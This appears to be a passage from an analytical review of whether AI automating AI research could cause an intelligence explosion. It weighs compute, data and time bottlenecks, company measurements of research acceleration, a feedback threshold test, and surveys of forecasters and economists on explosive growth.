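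As an easier first step, those companies could publish how quickly the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help show how much past progress came from labour and how much from computing.

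## Whether experiments, data and elapsed time limit automated research

If r is above 1, the supply of automated researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. But those researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, data to train new models, and time for each round of work to finish.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. If all the chips are busy, hiring more researchers may only lengthen the queue. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* adds this problem to the equation for ideas by splitting research effort, E, into two inputs:

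E = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour (human and AI), γ (gamma) is the weight on computing, and σ measures how easily labour can replace computing. The table shows what happens when K stays fixed and AI labour keeps growing.

| σ | Research effort as AI labour grows | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
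| Above 1 | Rises in proportion to labour | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Rises more slowly than labour | r above 1/(1−γ) |
| Below 1 | Levels off at a ceiling | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

If σ is exactly 1 and computing has half the weight, r must exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for AI. If σ is below 1, the condition is so strict that, if it were met, human researchers could have started an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

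Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, which measures how easily computing can replace labour, from what AI companies buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If it can easily replace labour, companies should buy so much more of it that its share of research spending rises; otherwise, that share should fall. They compared spending patterns with relative prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Computing's share rose, and they estimated σ at 2.58.

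The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment must be close in scale to the company's largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share on computing, as they would if labour could not replace experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

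Both estimates are more than two standard errors from 1, even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu calculate by simulation. The disagreement therefore comes much more from the choice of model than from random noise.

The data can't settle that choice. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of what they use for training, a ratio that the news outlet The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in the second version, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The wage data are also partly guesswork, since some figures come from job adverts and salary websites.

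One argument Whitfill and Wu give against the first version is that, if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. Some of that change may come from how they built the data, because they calculated research computing from the same training figures.

### Whether useful experiments have to keep growing

Suppose a company has enough research chips for 33 experiments, each 1% of the size of its largest training run. Its software then becomes twice as efficient, so it can run twice as many AI researchers. If experiments on models as capable as today's remain informative, each needs half as much computing power and the company can run 66. But if experiments must stay at 1% of the largest run, the company can still run only 33, because its next large model will again use the full stock of chips.

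Learning from smaller experiments would help. If experiments 0.1% the size of the largest run were enough, the company could run 330 of them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a one-off gain like this does not change the condition for lasting acceleration. For that, the smallest useful experiment has to keep shrinking relative to the largest run.

Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether experiments with small models can predict what will work in large ones. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this. But for some methods, success in small models may be little evidence of what works in frontier models.

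Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell over the past decade, yet software progress did not slow. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't strictly necessary for progress. The evidence is imperfect because some past progress came from easy improvements found by working at larger scales, and a fixed stock of chips would end those. In a 2026 essay on data, Forethought accepts that this loss "could very plausibly block" a software-driven explosion.

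A company could also train smaller models to free up computing for more experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that training now gets three times as much computing as research. Reversing that ratio would allow nine times as many near-frontier experiments. The largest model would get only a third as much computing, but about seven months of software progress at the recent pace would make up for that. The company could make this switch only once, but the extra experiments would come at a useful time, just as AI researchers became abundant.

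Companies could settle this by recording the size of the smallest experiment that correctly predicted each successful improvement, as a share of their largest run. If that share halves whenever software doubles in efficiency, the supply of experiments keeps pace with AI labour and computing does not block acceleration. If the share stays constant, the second version of the model is closer to the truth.

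### How high the ceiling might be

When σ is below 1, even unlimited AI labour can raise the pace of research only up to a ceiling. Forethought calculates that ceiling by giving labour and computing equal weight. The table also shows the ceiling if computing has two thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of AI companies' research spending.

| σ | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, two thirds on computing |
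|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Forethought thinks σ is higher for AI research than the capital-labour estimates given earlier, such as about 0.7 for US manufacturing. It finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up is less than tenfold, because a vast number of excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. Forethought therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1.

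That conclusion depends on the equal weights. With two thirds of the weight on computing, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of only about eight times, which is too low by Forethought's own argument. But the economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.

A ceiling would still allow a lot of progress. Suppose AI labour immediately makes software progress ten times as fast as today, the ceiling is ten, and β is 0.5. Software would improve about 100-fold in roughly a year before the pace fell back to today's level. At today's pace, the same improvement would take two and a half years. So a shortage of chips can rule out lasting acceleration and still allow a short intelligence explosion.

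Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software progress multiplies effective training computation by 100,000 in less than a year, despite the shortage of chips. That is about six years of software progress at the recent pace, which is much harder to achieve than doubling or tripling the speed of research. Forethought's later simulation gives a probability of about 60% for three years of progress in one year, but it effectively sets σ at 1 and so leaves out any hard ceiling.

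The two estimates conflict and neither is clearly better, so the evidence supports about even odds that a fixed stock of chips would rule out lasting acceleration. The chance that it would prevent even a threefold speed-up is much lower, perhaps 20%, because σ would have to be near or below the manufacturing estimate. If companies keep adding chips very quickly, as they have been, the shortage slows an explosion instead of blocking it, and the pace depends on how fast they can build chip factories and data centres.

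### Fast feedback and slow feedback

AI models have learned mainly from text that people wrote, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have found a substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded.

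Much of AI research suits this method. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new model learns faster. Whitfill and Wu cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent whose improvements cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%. In biology, by contrast, an agent may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond, and experiments are often expensive and their results noisy.

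Some parts of AI research also give slow feedback. Forethought notes that there is plenty of data on coding but far less on research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was good. If skills learned on coding tasks don't carry over, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Forethought therefore considers it plausible that a lack of data will significantly delay full automation of AI research, though it is more optimistic about what happens afterwards.

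### Forethought's case that data will not stop acceleration

Forethought considers what happens once an AI company could make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It expects data shortages to slow progress after that point, but not to stop it from accelerating.

The amount of data limits automated research less than experiments or elapsed time do. Software progress means reaching the same capability with less computing power and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not involve training on ever larger datasets, because processing them would take more chips.

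The quality of training data is harder to maintain than the quantity. Developers now buy much of their best data from human experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to make its own training examples, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual or by inventing problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

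AI may also struggle to use techniques it has only just invented. Today's models work well with the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. A new technique would have no such literature, and a few technical reports would not teach the models much, because they learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. AI that matches human researchers on existing methods could therefore fall behind them on new ones. Forethought calls this problem the "paradigm tax" and expects AI companies to deal with it by generating large amounts of practice material or by developing models that learn from fewer examples.

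Its main argument is that these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose it would otherwise take four months to get from human-level AI to a somewhat superhuman system and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. The second step is still much shorter, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

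The argument depends mostly on the assumption of equal proportions. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If producing good enough data made each doubling more than about 32% harder than the last, progress would stop accelerating. Making data could well get steadily harder as AI moves further beyond what people can demonstrate or check. Forethought also considers the opposite possibility, that approaching human level has already been slowing progress a little each year. In that case, progress could accelerate more easily once AI passed human level.

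Forethought accepts that better human data may also account for a large fraction of measured software progress. If it accounted for half and nothing replaced it, r would halve, and most estimates of r would fall below 1. Forethought expects AI-generated data to replace human data, as it already does in mathematics and programming, but nobody has shown that this works for research taste.

A reader of the essay raised the related objection that good research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI may need to learn from as few examples as people do before progress can accelerate at all. Forethought had already argued that AI could reach parity without this ability, because its speed and numbers would make up for needing more examples, and people would still do the work where data are scarce. An explosion could then happen earlier, but research would depend on people for longer.

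Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write in a 2026 note for METR that the evidence for a data, computing or experiment bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A 10% to 20% chance that data would block acceleration after full automation seems reasonable, given how well AI already learns from tasks whose results can be checked. Data is considerably more likely to cause a delay before full automation.

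Companies could test the paradigm tax directly by giving a model two sets of equally difficult tasks, one using well-known methods and the other using methods invented after its training. They could then compare how much practice the model needs to reach the same performance on each set. They could also track whether the cost of producing useful data rises with each generation of models.

### Data for the rest of the economy

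An intelligence explosion would not by itself give AI the data to do most other jobs, but Forethought expects it to produce better learning methods. These tend to carry over between fields even when trained models don't. For example, the AlphaZero method mastered both chess and Go, although a model trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of each job within four months.

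Companies may refuse to share such recordings because their knowledge protects them from competitors. Forethought thinks AI developers could offer enough money to persuade them, or train a separate system for each company. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

That seems optimistic for work with slow results. A recording shows what a nurse or a farmer did, but the patient's recovery or the harvest may come months later. AI could learn to copy good workers from the recordings and still need years of results to do much better than them. But copying them would still raise output greatly if AI labour were cheap. Slow results are therefore more likely to delay world economic growth of 30% than to prevent it permanently.

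### Why progress comes in rounds

Ord doubts that AI progress could reach infinity because each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the "generation time". In one round, an AI system might help design and train its successor, which then starts the next round. Standard growth equations leave out this time because they treat feedback as continuous.

Whether progress comes in discrete rounds or continuously matters a great deal when it accelerates. Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current level. If a round takes three months, capability is 2 after three months, 6 after six, 42 after nine and 1,806 after a year. After 15 months it is more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite because only five rounds fit into 15 months. In the continuous version of the same equation, capability reaches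 infinity after three months.

The result changes if rounds get shorter. If the first round takes three months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 30 months, and even a small, constant gain per round would make capability infinite by then. But rounds would have to last less than a second before the 30 months were over.

If the rounds can't get shorter than one month and each improves software by 30%, software improves almost threefold a year at the start. After about 20 months the rounds reach their minimum length, and software then improves about 23-fold a year. Ord stresses that this could still be dangerous, since research that simply ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

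Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model. In the model, whether improvements build on each other depends on how strong the feedback is compared with the growing difficulty of research, regardless of the delay between cycles. But the delay limits how fast they build up, however much research effort a company adds. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement one cycle later, the effect takes at least ten months to double with six-month cycles and less than two months with one-month cycles.

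### Training runs of three months or more

The longest step in a round is often the training run. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more. If a year held four such runs back to back, each new model would have to bring two and a half years' worth of improvement to fit ten years of progress into that year. Automated researchers could collect many improvements during a run, but they would have to wait for the next run to test them all together at full scale.

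Companies can avoid some of the wait for training runs. They can train a finished model further on particular skills, which takes less time than starting again. They can also use more efficient software to shorten the runs. If they devoted half of each efficiency gain (measured in doublings) to shorter runs and half to better models, cutting a run from three months to one week would take a 169-fold gain. A factor of 13 would shorten the run, and the other factor of 13 would improve the model.

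Some rounds are much faster. For example, an AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and organise its work, in seconds. But Ord expects gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much any of these alternatives to long training runs can achieve.

### How many researchers can work at once

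Another way to save time is to do more work in parallel. Trammell objects that the standard models put no limit on this. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 guarantees one only if coordination improves quickly enough.

The time experiments take is part of what limits automated research. Calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel but don't necessarily make each one faster. A laboratory also can't try every possible model at once. A model with ten trillion parameters, each with only two possible values, has so many possible settings that light could not cross a device storing all of them within the age of the universe.

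A lack of variety among AI researchers could also slow automated research, because copies of one model tend to think alike and may all pursue the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than any human team.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the more extreme claim that new insights come in sequence and adding agents doesn't help. This seems too strong, because ten groups exploring different ideas are more likely to find a good one than a single group is. The paper's point about speed is more useful. AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of thinking in less than four days, but faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. A project with six months of thinking and six months of waiting for results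 would still take slightly more than six months.

Elapsed time almost certainly rules out infinite growth. It would most likely cap the speed of an explosion. There is probably less than a 10% chance that it would keep AI progress near today's pace, since rounds of a few months leave room for growth several times as fast. The limit on parallel work could be more restrictive, because in the worst of Trammell's cases it prevents lasting acceleration. Nobody has measured how quickly this limit rises, so there is little basis for estimating how likely that case is.

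Trammell proposes a test much like the one for λ in the previous section. Increasingly large teams of AI agents would have a fixed time to make the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train. The results would show the team size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size changes. To measure how long each round of AI development takes, Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from checkable tasks.

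## How strong the feedback has been inside AI companies so far

AI agents already do much of the research at leading AI companies, so some of the predicted feedback should show up in company data. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how much research their AI systems do, and METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up as a result.

### How much of the research AI does

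Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. This is level 4 on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). AI did at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings draw on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the results depend on how well they judge it.

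The rise from about 1% early in the year to 26% may exaggerate how quickly the models improved. Work counts only once it reaches level 4, so a modest improvement can bring many tasks to that level at once.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. By the weak-link formula, if the 26% took no human time, research would become about 1.35 times as productive with σ at zero and 1.8 times with σ at one half. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise this work, or larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest.

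OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how long AI agents run with how long people work. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. An agent running around the clock counts as three workdays, so this is roughly one agent always running for each person. The comparison doesn't measure how useful an hour of an agent's time is.

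OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and researchers probably delegate tasks they expect agents to manage, so agents would do worse on research as a whole. High-level planning still makes up very little of what agents write.

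### Whether AI progress has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October.

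The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it is very uncertain about this estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

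Software progress must have sped up more than the index did. If software and additional computing power each produced half of the earlier gains, and only software progress accelerated, software is now improving about 2.8 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck in chips, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times during the investigation.

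Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. By early November it was telling investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling caused by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

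### The 15% threshold

Progress can double in speed without being able to keep accelerating by itself. Better tools may bring a large gain once, and Anthropic has also kept adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI progress would continue to speed up if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing. Their test multiplies three quantities:

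1. **The returns to research, r.** They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 1.
2. **The gain in capability from better software.** A 1% gain in efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points, so a doubling raises it by about 4.5 points. They infer this from how scores rise with training computation, and assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling computation.
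3. **The gain in research effort from better AI.** This is the percentage by which one more index point raises research productivity.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a 1% improvement in software raises the index by 0.065 points. This raises research effort by 1%, which eventually improves software by another 1%.

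Nobody has measured the third quantity directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

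At 9%, each software improvement leads to another that is a little under 60% as large, so successive improvements get smaller and smaller. For the average to be 15%, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

### How easily the result could change

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which may not be exactly 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. If the true gain were twofold, the estimate would fall from 9% to about 4% per point.

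Total research effort also rises by less than researchers' productivity does, because research needs chips as well as people. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

Estimates of how much more productive staff must become to double the pace of AI progress differ widely. Anthropic's own estimate implied about 40 times, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that figure and METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled were both right, Anthropic's estimate would have been too high. But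 METR considers the 12-fold figure very weak evidence.

However, the 9% is an average since early 2025, and the effect of each additional point has probably grown. If that effect started at zero and rose steadily, it would be about 18% for the latest point, already above the threshold. If the gain was twofold instead of fourfold, it would be about 9% for the latest point.

The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year and the growth of research effort is hard to measure. The table shows how the threshold changes with each of these two rates.

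| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (original value) | 3-fold (original value) | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 42% |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 10% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

The 10-fold estimate covers the whole process of developing a model, not just initial training as the original value does. If the 10-fold estimate is right, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. The 1.5-fold estimate comes from small models, so it matters mainly if progress at larger scales depended on growing computing power.

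METR's finding allows a rough check that doesn't use staff surveys. If software is improving 2.8 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it improve about 2.4 times as fast. Over at least 16 index points, that is at most 6% per point if λ is 1, and 12% if λ is 0.5. Both figures are below the 15% threshold, though they ignore the extra difficulty of finding ideas as software improves. They are also averages, so the latest models could be above the threshold.

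### Narrow gains and world output

Passing the test would not by itself mean faster growth in the world economy, because the feedback requires only the ability to improve algorithms, not the broader ability to do economically useful work.

The economic effects have been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. This is only moderate evidence that the gains will stay narrow, because firms take time to adopt new tools and most of the acceleration happened within the past year.

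Even the narrow acceleration could end early if AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no improvement to that step alone could more than double the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

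Narrow progress could still spread to other work, for instance if an AI system built to raise test scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### What a figure below the threshold implies for later systems

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that the AI systems of 2028 will pass the test. Today's weaker systems would probably fail it either way, with a probability of, say, 90% if the 2028 systems will pass and almost certainly if they won't. Learning that the current estimate is below the threshold therefore lowers the forecaster's probability only from 50% to about 47%.

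METR's result should count for more because METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Suppose a doubling of the pace is twice as likely if later systems will pass the test as it is if they won't. The probability that they will pass then rises from 47% to about 64%. The redactions and the possible bias in the index are good reasons not to use a ratio much larger than two. Before METR's assessment, Chan and colleagues also thought newer systems were probably approaching the threshold.

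The effect of better AI on research won't necessarily keep growing. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than the gains from spending on human researchers. The gains from later models may level off at a higher point, so repeating the experiment with each new model would help show whether the feedback is strengthening.

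The probability of explosive economic growth should change much less than the probability that AI progress sustains its own acceleration. If explosive growth is 30 percentage points more likely with such acceleration than without it, raising the probability of acceleration from 50% to 64% raises the probability of explosive growth by only about four points.

### Company data that would sharpen the test

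The most useful evidence would be a randomised trial that gave some research teams a newer model than others and compared their progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Opus 4.7, so a trial of those two would have to detect a 15% difference in progress. If the models were five points apart, the difference at the threshold would be twofold, which is much easier to detect.

The breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues propose would also allow another estimate of the third quantity. This estimate is the share spent on running AI multiplied by the value of one index point relative to simply running more AI researchers. Older studies put the value of an index point at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, running AI would have to take just over half of all research spending to meet the threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on running AI would fall slightly short. OpenAI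 has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but we can't tell from this how large the share has become.

Knowing how much computation was used to train each model since 2024 would help establish how fast software is improving, and so whether the threshold is nearer 7% or 18%. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Finally, companies could report what share of their technical advances AI produced and which algorithms it improved. This would show whether the gains are spreading beyond work that is easy to check.

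## What surveys of forecasters, AI researchers and economists show

Most survey respondents expect AI to become far more capable while economic growth stays within its historical range. No group's central forecast for growth comes near 30% a year, even in scenarios where AI outperforms people at most tasks.

### Six years of AI progress in two

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked the most direct question about an acceleration of AI. The participants were eight AI experts, chosen for technical or forecasting experience, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

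The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computation as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as high. Both groups thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate, and that a much faster build-up of computing power was unlikely.

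The participants then answered again, assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written for policymakers, attributes the 18% to forecasters in general, but it is the superforecasters' figure alone. The experts did, however, think a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

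The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas, whereas many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

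With eight experts, the median depends on the middle two answers. METR calls the results only suggestive. It reports that participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and that participants may have understood the definitions differently.

Both medians now look low. METR's October 2026 assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index had already sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Multiplying the two gives a pace about 3.8 times that of early 2024, above the threefold rate in the question. But the figures come from different sets of models, neither covers the full period from 2018, and the faster pace would have to last for two years.

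People who work on AI also disagree about how the acceleration would happen. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, some AI researchers expected little benefit from AI that removed bugs, ended failing experiments early and made every experiment more informative, while others thought the benefit could be very large.

### Growth if AI progress is rapid

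Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed survey on growth for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (about half from AI companies and half from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

The respondents forecast average US growth over five-year periods, first without any assumption about AI and then under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and costs no more than they do. Automated researchers finish years-long projects in months or days, and robots can work in almost any home or factory. The table shows the forecasts for 2045 to 2049.

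| Group | Median growth, no assumption | Median growth, rapid AI progress | Chance of growth above 10%, no assumption | Chance of growth above 10%, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, and they put the chance of growth above 10% in that scenario at 5.0%. Multiplying the two gives 0.7%, so the rapid scenario accounts for most of the 0.9% chance they gave to growth above 10% overall. Opinions varied a lot within each group. For the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts had a central forecast of at least 10%, and another quarter had one of about 3% or less.

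The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars, and some thought rapid progress could reduce output if it caused unrest or led many people to stop working. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 emphasised scientific breakthroughs. Some of them doubted that US output would still be a meaningful measure in such a world.

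A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives somewhat higher figures and covers more of the world. The institute regularly questions the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in June and July 2026 expected rapid AI progress to bring 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The forecast for developing economies was close to 6%, not much above their recent rate, which would put world growth between 5% and 6%. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in advanced economies and at least 11% in developing ones.

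### What the growth surveys did not measure

None of these figures is a probability of explosive growth. Karger and colleagues asked for a low forecast that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, a central forecast, and a high forecast that growth had a 10% chance of exceeding. They then fitted a bell curve to each person's answers. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median answers for 2045 to 2049 were 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. A bell curve through those numbers puts 30% growth about ten standard deviations above the centre, which makes its probability practically zero. But an economist who gave 30% growth a 5% chance could have reported the same three numbers.

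Anyone whose high forecast is 7% sees at most a 10% chance of growth above 7% in that period, and therefore at most a 10% chance of 30% growth. This applied to at least half the economists, even when they assumed rapid AI progress.

That limit applies to one country's average over five particular years. Explosive growth requires only one year of 30% growth in world output, which could come before 2045 or after 2049. The 2045 to 2049 forecast would not include a short burst in the 2030s. The probability of explosive growth this century could therefore be well above the 0.9% to 1.4% that economists and AI experts gave to growth above 10%, without contradicting their answers.

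The pilot study has the opposite limitation, because a threefold acceleration of AI would not by itself show up in output statistics. The experts' 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much growth they expect. Their answers on energy use are better evidence, because world energy use could hardly double in a year without an enormous amount of new construction. But only eight people gave those answers, and their views on the economic effects of AI seem to have been far more extreme than those of the 52 AI experts in the larger survey.

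### Whether the capability and growth forecasts fit together

If growth followed the economists' median forecasts, the US economy in 2050 would be about 40% larger after rapid AI progress than after slow progress. The weak-link formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much automation would produce that gain. With σ at one third, unlimited AI labour would raise output by 40% if it took over about a fifth of all tasks and displaced workers moved to the rest. If the workers did not move, AI would have to take over about half of all tasks.

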